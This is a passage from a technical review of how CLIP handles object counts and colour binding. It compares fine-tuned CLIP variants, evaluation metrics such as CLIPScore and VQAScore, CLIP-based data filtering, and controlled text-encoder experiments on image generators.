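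Another reply, *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025), reports similar progress on SugarCrepe++. Its model averaged 69.8% when matching pictures with captions, against 60.0% for the original CLIP. CE-CLIP, an earlier model trained on hard negatives, scored 55.7%.

### Recognition, and harder tests

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on ImageNet, as the ImageNet column shows. DAC-LLM lost 12 points and TripletCLIP more than 8, so a search engine that adopted either model would get worse at recognising ordinary objects. But CLIC lost about one point and the counting model none, probably because both kept ordinary CLIP training going alongside the new task.

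Most of these models still do poorly on harder tests. On Winoground, CLIC trained on RedCaps raised CLIP's group score from 8.7% to 10.7%, where guessing gives 16.7%. Applied to CLIPS, a newer and larger model, it reached 15.2%. Winoground includes other difficulties, but Miranda and colleagues also found little or no improvement on BiSCoR-Ctrl, a controlled test of compositional matching, where CLIP scored 1.4, NegCLIP 1.8 and TripletCLIP 1.2. Their own method, which matches parts of the picture with parts of the caption, scored 15.1 when trained on COCO. Training it on a set with generated hard negatives raised its SugarCrepe score but lowered its BiSCoR-Ctrl score to 13.2.

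### Short phrases instead of false captions

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues avoid invented captions in *No Hard Negatives Required*, published in March 2026. They argue that long captions make binding unnecessary, because a list of the words in a long caption is usually enough to find its picture. A short phrase such as "a red couch" requires binding if another picture in the batch shows a grey couch and a red lamp, because both pictures contain the concepts "red" and "couch".

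C2LIP starts from SigLIP and uses standard language software to extract phrases from captions. One added loss matches each phrase with the vector of the whole picture. Another matches it with a vector that combines the relevant patches, selected using the phrase. This patch selection happens only in training, so the finished model still compares one picture vector with one caption vector.

The experiment has a useful control. Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP on exactly the same three million pictures and captions with its ordinary loss. These are the SugarCrepe results for attributes:

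| Model | Attribute replaced | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Same data, ordinary loss | 87.4% | 74.2% |
| With phrase loss | 89.7% | 78.5% |
| With phrase and patch losses | 89.2% | 78.8% |

The new captions account for about 3 of the 7 points gained on swaps. The added losses account for the rest, nearly all of it from the phrase loss. The paper claims that pooling completely destroys the link between nouns and adjectives, and it added the patch loss to address this. The patch loss's small effect counts against that claim, as do Koishigarina and colleagues' probes, which found the link in CLIP's pooled vectors.

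C2LIP also does well on SugarCrepe++, which includes harmless rewordings. Its accuracy on swapped attributes was 66.2%, compared with 56.3% for the original SigLIP and 55.0% for NegCLIP. Across all kinds of swap, CLIC was more accurate than C2LIP (59.0% against 55.2%), although it started from a weaker model. C2LIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, while the control's fell by only 0.2 points, so the added loss terms caused most of the drop. Pham and colleagues suggest that attention to the whole scene lowers accuracy on a test that rewards naming the main object.

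The method still needs suitable pictures in the batch. Pham and colleagues think another picture is quite likely to show a couch and something red, but they don't report how often this happens in their batches of 768. It may almost never happen for rarer objects. The loss also counts the phrase "red couch" as false for every other picture in the batch, including any that show a red couch.

### Data and objective as causes

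Adding hard negatives changes both the data and the objective. But LABCLIP succeeded on rendered scenes without added false captions, which suggests that the ordinary contrastive loss can reward binding when a batch contains the swapped captions, as is rare with web captions.

The comparison by Paiss and colleagues suggests that counts blur partly because of incomplete or irrelevant captions and partly because the model can usually reduce its loss without using the number. Removing only one of these causes leaves most of the problem.

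The evidence for colours is less complete. Better captions may help a good deal even without hard negatives. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, CLIPS, which was trained partly on machine-written captions, scored 60.6% on SugarCrepe++ swaps, while CLIPA, a model of similar size, scored 45.8%. But the two also differ in their training method, so the captions may not explain the whole gap.

Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned its object vectors case by case. That could explain why fine-tuning gives uneven gains, while the small models trained from scratch handled new objects almost perfectly. Retraining those small models on the same scenes, but without the swapped objects as wrong answers, would show whether the wrong answers are essential. If the models still learned to bind, varied scenes would be enough. If they failed, more web data of the usual kind would probably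 not help much.

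## Similarity as a score for generated images and training data

Fine-tuned versions of CLIP separate counts and colours better, but many people still use the original model's cosine similarity to grade generated pictures, choose training data for new models and train image generators. A small margin between the scores for "three dogs" and "four dogs" therefore affects these tasks as well as search results.

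### CLIPScore

To compute CLIPScore, Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" in front of a machine-written caption and take

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(u\cdot v,\;0)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of the picture and the caption. The factor of 2.5 stretches the narrow range of real cosines to roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore grades captions well. Hessel and colleagues took 250 of their own photographs that had never been online and captioned each one with two systems. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most of the three human judges preferred 86% of the time, while agreement among the judges was 93%.

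Grading generated pictures reverses the task, because the caption stays fixed and the pictures vary. Suppose a generator draws two pictures for "three dogs". One has three dogs half hidden in grass, and the other has four dogs in clear view. If the correct number adds 0.004 to the cosine similarity, as in the example of numbers on a circle, and the clearer view adds 0.006, the picture with four dogs scores higher.

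| Picture | From the dogs | From the number | Cosine | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dogs, half hidden | 0.270 | 0.010 | 0.280 | 0.700 |
| Four dogs, in clear view | 0.276 | 0.006 | 0.282 | 0.705 |

A picture with the wrong number of objects can get a higher CLIPScore than one with the right number. Averaging over many pictures doesn't help much, since a generator that drew an extra dog in every picture would lose only 0.01 in average CLIPScore.

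### VQAScore

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed using a joint scorer instead. Their VQAScore, named after visual question answering, turns the prompt into a question such as: Does this figure show "three dogs"? Please answer yes or no. A model processes the picture and the question together, and the score is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes":

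$$\text{VQAScore}=P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{picture, question})$$

The probability of a "Yes" is more useful than the answer itself because these models tend to answer "Yes" too often. In one test, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No". Two pictures that both get a "Yes" can still have different probabilities.

Lin and colleagues built their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, to compute VQAScore. It connects a CLIP image encoder to FlanT5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and was trained on 665,000 examples of visual question answering. On Winoground examples that involve counting, VQAScore had a group score of 54.9%, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore and 16.7% for guessing. The VQAScore and CLIPScore results are consistent with a set of only 51 examples, of which VQAScore would have passed 28 and CLIPScore four. On simpler examples that involve attributes,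 VQAScore had 59.4% and CLIPScore 13.0%.

VQAScore still uses a CLIP encoder for images, so the improvement doesn't require a new way of encoding them. But it uses CLIP-FlanT5, which keeps many vectors per image, has a much larger language model and was trained on questions with known answers. We can't tell from the comparison how much each of these differences contributed.

Some other methods split a prompt into several short questions, which can again lose track of which description belongs to which person or object. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, one such method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?" With the same CLIP-FlanT5 model, three such methods had Winoground group scores between 9.8% and 16.0%, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore.

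Scoring an image by asking short questions about it can work well for simple colour prompts. In *T2I-FineEval*, Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025) compared several metrics with human ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On colour prompts, a question-answering metric called B-VQA averaged 0.62, and their own method, which also cuts the picture into separate objects, averaged 0.64. They used CLIPScore only for non-spatial relations between objects, where it averaged 0.18 and their method averaged 0.30.

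### Choosing the best of several pictures

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) provides a larger comparison with human ratings. It has 1,600 prompts from professional designers, and three people rated how well each generated picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5. The paper measured how often a metric matched the human ratings on which of two pictures was better, or on whether they were tied. On counting prompts, CLIPScore matched the human ratings for 50.6% of pairs and VQAScore for 59.2%. VQAScore's advantage was larger on simpler prompts involving attributes, where the figures were 46.8% and 63.8%.

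A good metric can also improve a generator's output without retraining, by choosing the best of several pictures. To test this, the researchers had DALL-E 3 and SD-XL each generate nine pictures per prompt for 800 of the prompts. The table gives the average human rating of the chosen pictures. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences, and the last row gives the result of choosing by the human ratings themselves.

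| Chosen by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| CLIPScore | 4.05 | 4.01 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
| PickScore | 4.09 | 4.09 | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| Human ratings | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 |

The paper states that choosing images by CLIPScore left ratings the same or lower. That fits DALL-E 3's results, but SD-XL's ratings rose slightly. For DALL-E 3 prompts that needed skills such as counting, comparison or logic, choosing from nine images by CLIPScore lowered the average rating from 3.77 to 3.73, while choosing by VQAScore raised it to 4.05. A change of a few hundredths could be chance, but CLIPScore was clearly of little use for these prompts.

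The paper also describes VQAScore as two to three times as effective as rival metrics. With nine DALL-E 3 pictures, it raised ratings by 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the best rival, a question-splitting method called Davidsonian. With nine SD-XL pictures, its lead was smaller (0.26 against 0.17 for PickScore), and with three, the lead almost disappeared.

Choosing from nine pictures by VQAScore gave about 40% of the improvement that choosing by human ratings would have given. The improvement from human ratings is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used both to choose the pictures and to grade them.

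### Where VQAScore fails

VQAScore counts small groups reasonably well but makes mistakes with larger ones. *GenAI-Bench* found this by examining cases where the score disagreed with people. VQAScore also missed details that filled only a small part of the picture, and misread ambiguous prompts, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. The paper predicts that higher image resolution and stronger language models will help.

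Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised agreement with people from 59.2% to 64.0% on counting prompts and from 63.8% to 69.3% on attributes.

The original model, CLIP-FlanT5, is also too coarse for comparing similar generators. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators that shared most of their design and found that CLIP-FlanT5 couldn't distinguish them well enough. They switched to GPT-4o, whose scores varied randomly by at most 0.003. But OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4o, which would make old scores hard to reproduce.

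Even a precise score can mislead if the generators being compared have different settings. Wang and colleagues found that VQAScore depended strongly on guidance strength, which controls how closely a generator follows its prompt. This setting may have mattered more than the choice of text encoder, so they kept it the same for all their generators.

### Filtering training data

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets besides LAION-5B whose builders used the cosine from OpenAI's CLIP to discard web pairs below a cut-off. LAION-400M used a cut-off of 0.3. DataComp kept the top 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

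A filter like this removes captions unrelated to their pictures, but it will miss most captions with a wrong number. If a wrong number lowers the cosine by 0.004, it changes the decision only for pairs within 0.004 of the cut-off. A photograph of three dogs with the caption "four dogs" and a cosine of 0.30 passes easily.

Nobody seems to have measured whether CLIP filtering raises or lowers the share of captions with correct counts or colours. The earlier figures for LAION, such as 1.7% of captions with a visible count, describe the data after filtering, and there are no matching figures for the unfiltered pool. Hong and colleagues compared demographic groups and types of website before and after filtering, but not counts or colours.

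The closest evidence is about digits in captions. In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found numbers in 48.6% of the captions left after CLIP filtering kept the top 30% of a DataComp pool. They write that filtering increases the share of captions without numbers, but their figures compare two filters and not the filtered and unfiltered pools. Many of the numbers, such as those in phone models and phrases like "View 18 of 50", also aren't counts of visible objects.

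Xu and colleagues suspected that such numbers cause the filter to discard good pairs. In one example, a caption with a wrong number scored higher than the correct caption. They deleted numbers and bracketed text from captions before computing the cosine. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly worse on ImageNet when the filter kept 30% of the pairs (4.8% accuracy instead of 5.1%) and slightly better when it kept 40% (4.6% instead of 4.4%).

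*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found in LAION-2B that CLIP filtering favours captions that repeat text visible in the picture. A product photograph with "set of 3" printed on it could therefore pass the filter because of the printed words, even if the three objects contributed almost nothing to the score. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) proposes computing the cosine similarity on a mirror image of each picture, which makes the text hard for CLIP to recognise but leaves the objects recognisable.

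Stricter filtering doesn't appear to select captions that help models learn binding. In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) trained small CLIP models on different shares of the image-caption pairs in CC3M. SugarCrepe accuracy was 57.7% with all the data, peaked at 58.3% with the top 70% and fell to 57.9% with the top 50%. These differences are small and each result comes from a single training run, so the exact peak isn't reliable.

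Go and colleagues then tried a finer filter that replaced one noun at a time with a meaningless word and measured how much the cosine similarity fell. Keeping the captions with the largest average falls improved accuracy on a test of relations by 1.0 point over ordinary CLIP filtering with the same amount of data. The method doesn't replace number or colour words, and if it did, it would still rely on CLIP's own score, which barely changes when "three" becomes "four".

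### Raising the score on purpose

The cosine is a smooth function of the picture's pixels, so a program can raise the score by following the gradient to change the picture. In the simplest case, this moves the picture's vector straight towards the caption's. If "three dogs" and "four dogs" have a cosine of 0.99, a small step that raises the score for "three dogs" by 0.010 also raises the score for "four dogs" by about 0.0099, because almost all of the improvement comes from what the two captions share.

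*FASTER* (2026), which presents an image-editing method, includes a single example of this kind of failure. When the task was to add sunglasses to a picture, optimising CLIPScore raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding any, while a different form of guidance added visible sunglasses but reached only 0.271. These values are probably plain cosines, without CLIPScore's factor of 2.5.

Training a generator with a CLIP reward can nevertheless improve its counts and colours. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, trained Show-o, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, to draw pictures that CLIP scores highly. For each prompt, Show-o draws a group of pictures. If picture $j$ has the score $R_j$, its advantage is

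$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{average score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Luo and colleagues tested the result on GenEval, which checks generated pictures for the requested objects, numbers and colours:

| GenEval task | Show-o | After training with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
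| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Part of the gain on colours probably has little to do with binding. A picture can't have the right colours on two objects unless both objects are present, and the trained model draws both far more often. Dividing the colour score by the two-object score estimates how often the colours are right when both objects are present. This rate rises from 54% to 66%, a much smaller gain than the doubling in the table. The estimate is rough because the two tasks use different prompts.

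The gain on counting is harder to explain away. A weak score can still work in training because its errors partly cancel over many pictures. Suppose the right number adds 0.004 to the cosine, while irrelevant details make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. A picture with the right number then scores higher than one with the wrong number only 56% of the time. This helps little in choosing between two pictures, but over thousands of comparisons, pictures with the right number consistently score higher more often than not.

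Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. If CLIP consistently gives higher scores to large, centred objects, training will produce more of them too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and agreement with the prompt. Each introduced its own bias, and all missed visible defects. The paper's remedy is an extra reward that detects such defects.

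A score that is not used in training can reveal over-optimisation. When *FASTER* optimised ImageReward too strongly, ImageReward hardly rose any further, while CLIPScore, which was not the target, got worse, as did two other measures.

### Cost and choice

Hessel and colleagues used CLIPScore to score about 4,000 picture-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, scoring all 14,400 pictures from the best-of-nine test would take under four minutes. Scoring DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion pairs would take about six years on the same card, or about two days on a thousand of them.

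CLIP-FlanT5's language model has about 130 times as many parameters as the image encoder that Hessel and colleagues used. If running time grew in proportion, VQAScore would take nearly 800 years to score the same pool on one card. Actual times depend on the hardware and input length, but a joint scorer of this size is impractical for a first pass over web data.

In data filtering, joint scorers need more compute than CLIP because they are larger models. A search engine can reuse stored vectors, but a data filter compares each picture only with its own caption, so it gains nothing from storing them. A joint scorer as small as CLIP could therefore need about as much compute. *The Devil is in the Details* uses CLIP for most of the filtering and BLIP's joint scorer to remove a small number of bad pairs that CLIP missed.

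For generated pictures, a joint scorer such as VQAScore is usually the better choice. Scoring nine candidates takes nine passes through the model, which is typically far less computation than generating them. CLIPScore is good enough for checking whether a picture shows any dogs. If the prompt asks for a dozen dogs, even VQAScore is unreliable, and an object detector or a person should do the counting.

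## Controlled experiments on image generators

Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into the vectors that guide the drawing. If such a generator draws four dogs for "three dogs", the fault could lie in CLIP, in the network that draws the picture, or in the random noise that the network starts from. The most informative experiments change one of these parts and keep the others fixed.

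### How the prompt reaches the picture

The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. At each step, a network uses the noisy picture and the prompt to estimate which noise to remove.

In DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator from 2022, the prompt passes through a single CLIP vector. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe its two stages. First, a network called the prior takes the caption $y$, along with CLIP's text vector for it, and generates a CLIP image vector $u$ that a suitable picture might have. A diffusion model called the decoder then draws a picture $x$ from $u$. The probability of a picture given its caption is therefore

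$$P(x\mid y)=P(u\mid y)\,P(x\mid u,y)$$

The diffusion version of the prior also uses the match score directly. It generates two image vectors for each prompt and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the caption's vector. If one vector represented a red cube and a blue ball and the other a blue cube and a red ball, CLIP's results on swapped colours suggest that this choice would be little better than chance.

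The decoder also receives the caption through a second text encoder, which Ramesh and colleagues took from GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that doesn't rely on CLIP for its text. They hoped this encoder would supply what CLIP misses, such as binding, but report that it "offers little help in this regard". This may be partly because training omitted the caption half of the time but the CLIP vector only a tenth of the time, which encouraged the decoder to rely on the vector.

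DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at giving each of two cubes the right colour. Ramesh and colleagues also encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them from the image vector. The redrawn pictures often mixed up objects and attributes, even though this process used neither the prior nor a caption's vector. For simple scenes, linear probes can recover which colour belongs to which object from CLIP's image vectors, so the decoder may have failed to use a weak signal in them.

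Another test shows that the decoder can recover content that the match score doesn't reflect. Ramesh and colleagues gave CLIP a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" written over it. CLIP assigned the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The decoder still mostly drew apples from the same image vector, and never drew an iPod.

Stable Diffusion takes a different route. It has no need for an image vector, because its network reads CLIP's token states through cross-attention. At each position in the picture, the network computes a vector $q$ from the current noisy image. Learned matrices turn each token state into two further vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $r_j$. The position then receives a weighted average of the values:

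$$\sum_j a_j\,r_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{\,q\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The image region where a cube is forming can take most of its information from the token "cube". If that token's state also records "red", the cube can get the right colour. The learned matrices can pick out directions in the token states that CLIP's match score barely uses. A near-chance score on swapped colours is therefore direct evidence about DALL-E 2, but only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion.

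Many later generators read token states and also add a pooled text vector to the signal that encodes how much noise is left. *oboro* (2025), which presents another generator, describes a shift from CLIP alone to CLIP combined with T5, a Google language model trained only on text. Some of the newest generators use a large language model instead.

| Generator | Text encoder | What the drawing network receives |
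|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP and its own encoder | One CLIP image vector, caption tokens |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Token states |
| SD-XL | Two CLIP encoders | Token states, pooled vector |
| Imagen | T5 | Token states, pooled vector |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | Token states from both, pooled CLIP vector |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | T5 token states, pooled CLIP vector |
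| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3 | Language model states |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Language model states |

### Replacing the text encoder

In the first well-known comparison of encoders, Saharia, Chan and colleagues at Google (2022) built the image generator Imagen around the largest version of T5 and tested it against an Imagen that used CLIP's text encoder. They reported the results in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. The two models did about equally well on captions from COCO. But on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts, people thought the T5 model's images matched the prompts better in all 11 categories, including colour and object count.

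The tie on COCO is weak evidence that the encoders are equally good. Saharia and colleagues graded most such comparisons with CLIP's match score and a measure of image quality, and they acknowledge that CLIP is "ineffective at counting". COCO's captions also require little binding, since CLIP can still match many of them to the right photographs after their words are shuffled.

The DrawBench results don't show why T5 did better than CLIP's text encoder. T5 was trained only on text, but it is also many times larger. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the language model improved Imagen more than enlarging the network that generates the image, so size could account for much of the difference.

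Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2025. They trained every generator with the same version of Stable Diffusion's drawing network, the same 46 million images and the same number of steps, and changed only the text encoder and the layers they read from it. A linear layer converted each encoder's states to a common size. The scores below are average VQAScores from GPT-4o.

| Text encoder | Parameters | Attributes | Counting | All prompts |
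|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.35 billion | 0.612 | 0.529 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2, last layer | 1.5 billion | 0.654 | 0.575 | 0.655 |
| Mistral, last layer | 7 billion | 0.667 | 0.576 | 0.675 |
| Mistral, all layers | 7 billion | 0.774 | 0.699 | 0.769 |
| T5-XXL, last layer | 4.7 billion | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.741 |
| gte-Qwen2, last layer | 7 billion | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.482 |
| bge-Gemma2, all layers | 9 billion | 0.787 | 0.745 | 0.789 |

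Replacing CLIP with T5 raised the score by 0.125 on attributes and 0.148 on counting. The average gain over all prompts was 0.119, so most of T5's advantage was not specific to attributes or counting. The gains were larger on prompts that compare objects (0.195) or distinguish between similar ones (0.250).

Averaging all of Mistral's layers, after scaling them to a similar size, raised scores by 0.107 on attributes and 0.123 on counting compared with using only the last layer. These gains are nearly as large as those from replacing CLIP with T5, even though the language model and its weights stayed the same. The last layer of a language model specialises in predicting the next word, while earlier layers seem to represent the prompt in a form that the drawing network can use more easily. Wang and colleagues don't report a version of CLIP that averages its layers, so some of CLIP's disadvantage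 may come from which of its layers the generator uses.

Size alone doesn't explain the scores. The worst encoder, gte-Qwen2, has 20 times as many parameters as CLIP. Its developers fine-tuned a language model to produce one good vector for a whole text, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of training can make the states of individual tokens less useful. CLIP's training also rewards only one vector per caption, so the same explanation could apply to it. But this kind of fine-tuning doesn't always hurt, since two other encoders that had it did better than the language models they came from.

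CLIP was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 77 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a language model to expand both the training captions and the test prompts, so CLIP may not have received the end of some long prompts.

The scores also show roughly how much failure remains without CLIP. With CLIP, the generator fell 0.471 short of a perfect counting score. With T5, 69% of that shortfall remained, and with bge-Gemma2, the best encoder, 54% remained. For attributes, the figures are 68% and 55%. The true failure rates may be lower, because GPT-4o may not give a probability of 1 to every correct picture. But some of the improvement came from larger encoders and longer inputs, so removing CLIP accounts for less of it than these figures imply.

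### Token states and colour binding

Other experiments keep CLIP and alter its token states. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so each state can contain information only about its own token and those before it. In "a red cube and a blue ball", the state for "cube" can contain information about "red" but not "blue", while the state for "ball" can contain information about either colour.

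The states after the last word also come after both colours. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 positions. "A photo of a blue apple" fills eight, including the start and end markers, and leaves 69 padding positions, each of which can contain a summary of the whole prompt.

*Magnet* (2024) tested whether the colour of an object comes from the object's own token or from these later states. The paper encoded prompts such as "red chair", "black sheep" and "blue apple", along with versions that left out the colour. It then generated pictures from four mixtures of the states:

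| Object's token | End marker and padding |
|---|---|
| With colour | With colour |
| Without colour | With colour |
| With colour | Without colour |
| Without colour | Without colour |

Removing the colour information from the end marker and padding significantly changed the object's colour in the picture. Cross-attention to token states therefore doesn't fully avoid CLIP's pooling problem, since CLIP also takes its pooled embedding from the end marker. The extra copies of "blue" probably help when there is one object, but with two objects the same positions contain both colours, and each object can receive the wrong one.

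*Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) traces wrong colours in Stable Diffusion to two sources. First, CLIP's text encoder mixes information from the wrong words into a token's embedding, as when the embedding of "ball" includes too much from "red". Second, the image-generating network is poorly matched to the text encoder, so it doesn't make the best use of the encoder's output.

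The paper's remedy, WiCLP, replaces each token state with a linear combination of the states in a small window around it:

$$h'_i=\sum_{j=-s}^{s}W_j\,h_{i+j}+b$$

Here $h_i$ is the state of token $i$, and $s$ sets the width of the window. Training adjusts the matrices $W_j$ and the constant $b$ but leaves CLIP and the drawing network unchanged. WiCLP did better than earlier methods on tests of attribute binding, with little loss of image quality on ordinary prompts.

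This result resembles LABCLIP's, which improved CLIP's matching by multiplying its text vectors by one matrix. A linear map can't add information about the prompt, so the right pairing must have been available somewhere in the original states. But the examples used to train the map to separate colours may matter as much as its form. The paper also leaves numbers largely unexplored, so WiCLP is no evidence that a similar correction would help with "four books".

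*Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) still blames CLIP-based text encoders for attribute leakage in its own pictures, where attributes such as colour spread to the wrong object. It cites the matching tests by Lewis and colleagues as evidence, but those tests used pooled embeddings and a dot product, so they can't show what a network with access to the token states could have done.

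### Same noise, different number

In November 2026, Yue and Vance published the most detailed controlled study of numbers so far. They tested five open generators with prompts such as "a photo of twelve cribs". In these generators, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Yue and Vance could therefore change only the number in the prompt and attribute any difference in the picture to it.

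People counted 3,088 of the pictures without seeing the prompts. Two people counted each picture, and a third person counted it if the first two disagreed. They rarely miscounted test pictures with a known number of objects. Generated crowds were harder to count, and the first two people agreed on only 50% to 82% of them, depending on the study. For large crowds of the same kind, repeated counts usually differed by only a few objects.

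Exact-count accuracy says little about requests above ten, because a generator that roughly follows the number and one that ignores it both nearly always miss. Yue and Vance instead measured whether larger requests give more objects. If $n(c)$ is the number of objects drawn when the prompt asks for $c$, the order score for requests $c<c'$ with the same noise is

$$\text{order}=\Pr\big[\,n(c')>n(c)\;\big|\;n(c')\neq n(c)\,\big]$$

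A generator that draws 8 cribs for "twelve" and 11 for "twenty-five" gets both counts wrong but still draws more cribs for the larger number. An ordering score of 1 means the larger request always produces more objects, and 0.5 means it doesn't consistently produce more or fewer.

For comparison, they simulated a loose estimator, which multiplies each request by a random factor. It drew the exact number only 5% to 7% of the time for requests from 12 to 30, yet its order score for 12 to 25 was between 0.72 and 0.80. These are the generators' results, based on people's counts of 16 kinds of object:

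| Generator | Order, 2 to 8 | Order, 12 to 25 | Order, pairs with 30 | Exact, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 4% |
| SD-XL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 21% |

All five generators follow numbers from two to eight, but following a number is much easier than drawing it exactly. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the exact number in only 36% of its pictures in this range.

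When prompts request between 12 and 25 objects, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following the requested number. Stable Diffusion's typical count stays between 4.5 and 8.5 whatever the request, and FLUX.1-dev's falls to one or two when thirty objects are requested. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image follow the requested number about as well as the loose estimator, and their typical counts rise to between 16 and 20. The individual scores are imprecise because only 16 kinds of object were tested (0.57 could be anything from 0.43 to 0.69), but both of these generators did better than the two weakest when compared on the same objects.

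Three of the five generators did clearly worse on pairs that included thirty. Part of the drop may come from the word "thirty" itself, because FLUX.2 [klein] seemed to draw fewer objects for it than it did on average for "twenty-seven" and "thirty-five". This evidence is weak because one of three automatic counters showed no such dip.

The ranking doesn't fit the idea that CLIP is the main problem. SD-XL, which has only CLIP encoders, scored higher on requests for 12 to 25 objects than the two generators that also use T5, although the differences could be due to chance. On another set of 16 kinds of object, chosen because a detector could recognise them easily, SD-XL scored 0.77 on requests for 12 to 30 objects and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.52. The best two generators don't use CLIP, but they are also newer and differ from the others in training data and design.

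### Why a large number has no direction

Yue and Vance looked more closely at Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They compared the effect of changing the number in the prompt with the effects of other changes, including new starting noise, digits instead of words ("12" for "twelve") and "a photograph of" instead of "a photo of".

They also replaced only the fine detail of the noise. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different sizes. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the transforms of two random noises and $r$ is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image, the mixed noise is

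$$z_f=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\mathbf 1[r\le f]\,F_1+\mathbf 1[r>f]\,F_2\big]$$

With $f=8$, everything coarser than about an eighth of the picture comes from the first noise, and all finer detail comes from the second.

The next table gives the average change in $\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of objects found by an automatic counter. A change of 0.5 means $1+n$ grew or shrank by a factor of about 1.65. The layout column gives the correlation between small greyscale copies of the two pictures for large requests.

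| What changes | Layout kept | Effect at 2, 4 and 8 | Effect at 12, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| All the noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Words to digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photo" to "photograph" | not given | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Fine noise only | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When a prompt asks for only a few objects, changing the requested number affects the count more than anything else, and in the right direction. When it asks for many, writing "12" instead of "twelve" changes the count almost as much as asking for twenty. The composition stays mostly the same, but the number of objects shifts as if at random. Counts made by people gave similar results, with changes of 0.43 for a new requested number, 0.53 for new noise and 0.30 for new fine noise, compared with 0.12 when other people recounted the same pictures.

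The text vectors contain the number, since a linear regression can put large numbers in order from T5's states about as well as from CLIP's pooled vector. The number also arrives early enough to affect the count. Yue and Vance swapped one number for another during short stretches of the 40 drawing steps. Swapping "two" and "four" in the first five steps changed the count in 58% of the pictures, and 76% of those changes were towards the new number. Swapping "twelve" and "twenty-five" in the same steps changed the count in 64% of the pictures, but only 46% of those changes were towards the new number.

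When a large number in the prompt changes, the image-generating network responds mostly to the change in wording rather than the change in quantity. Changing "two" to "four" altered its output 2.8 times as much as changing "two" to "2", but changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" altered it only 1.3 times as much as changing "twelve" to "12".

Several attempts to give large numbers a direction failed:

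- Yue and Vance amplified the difference between the network's outputs for "twelve" and "twenty-five" during the first ten steps. The order score was 0.41, no better than without the amplification.
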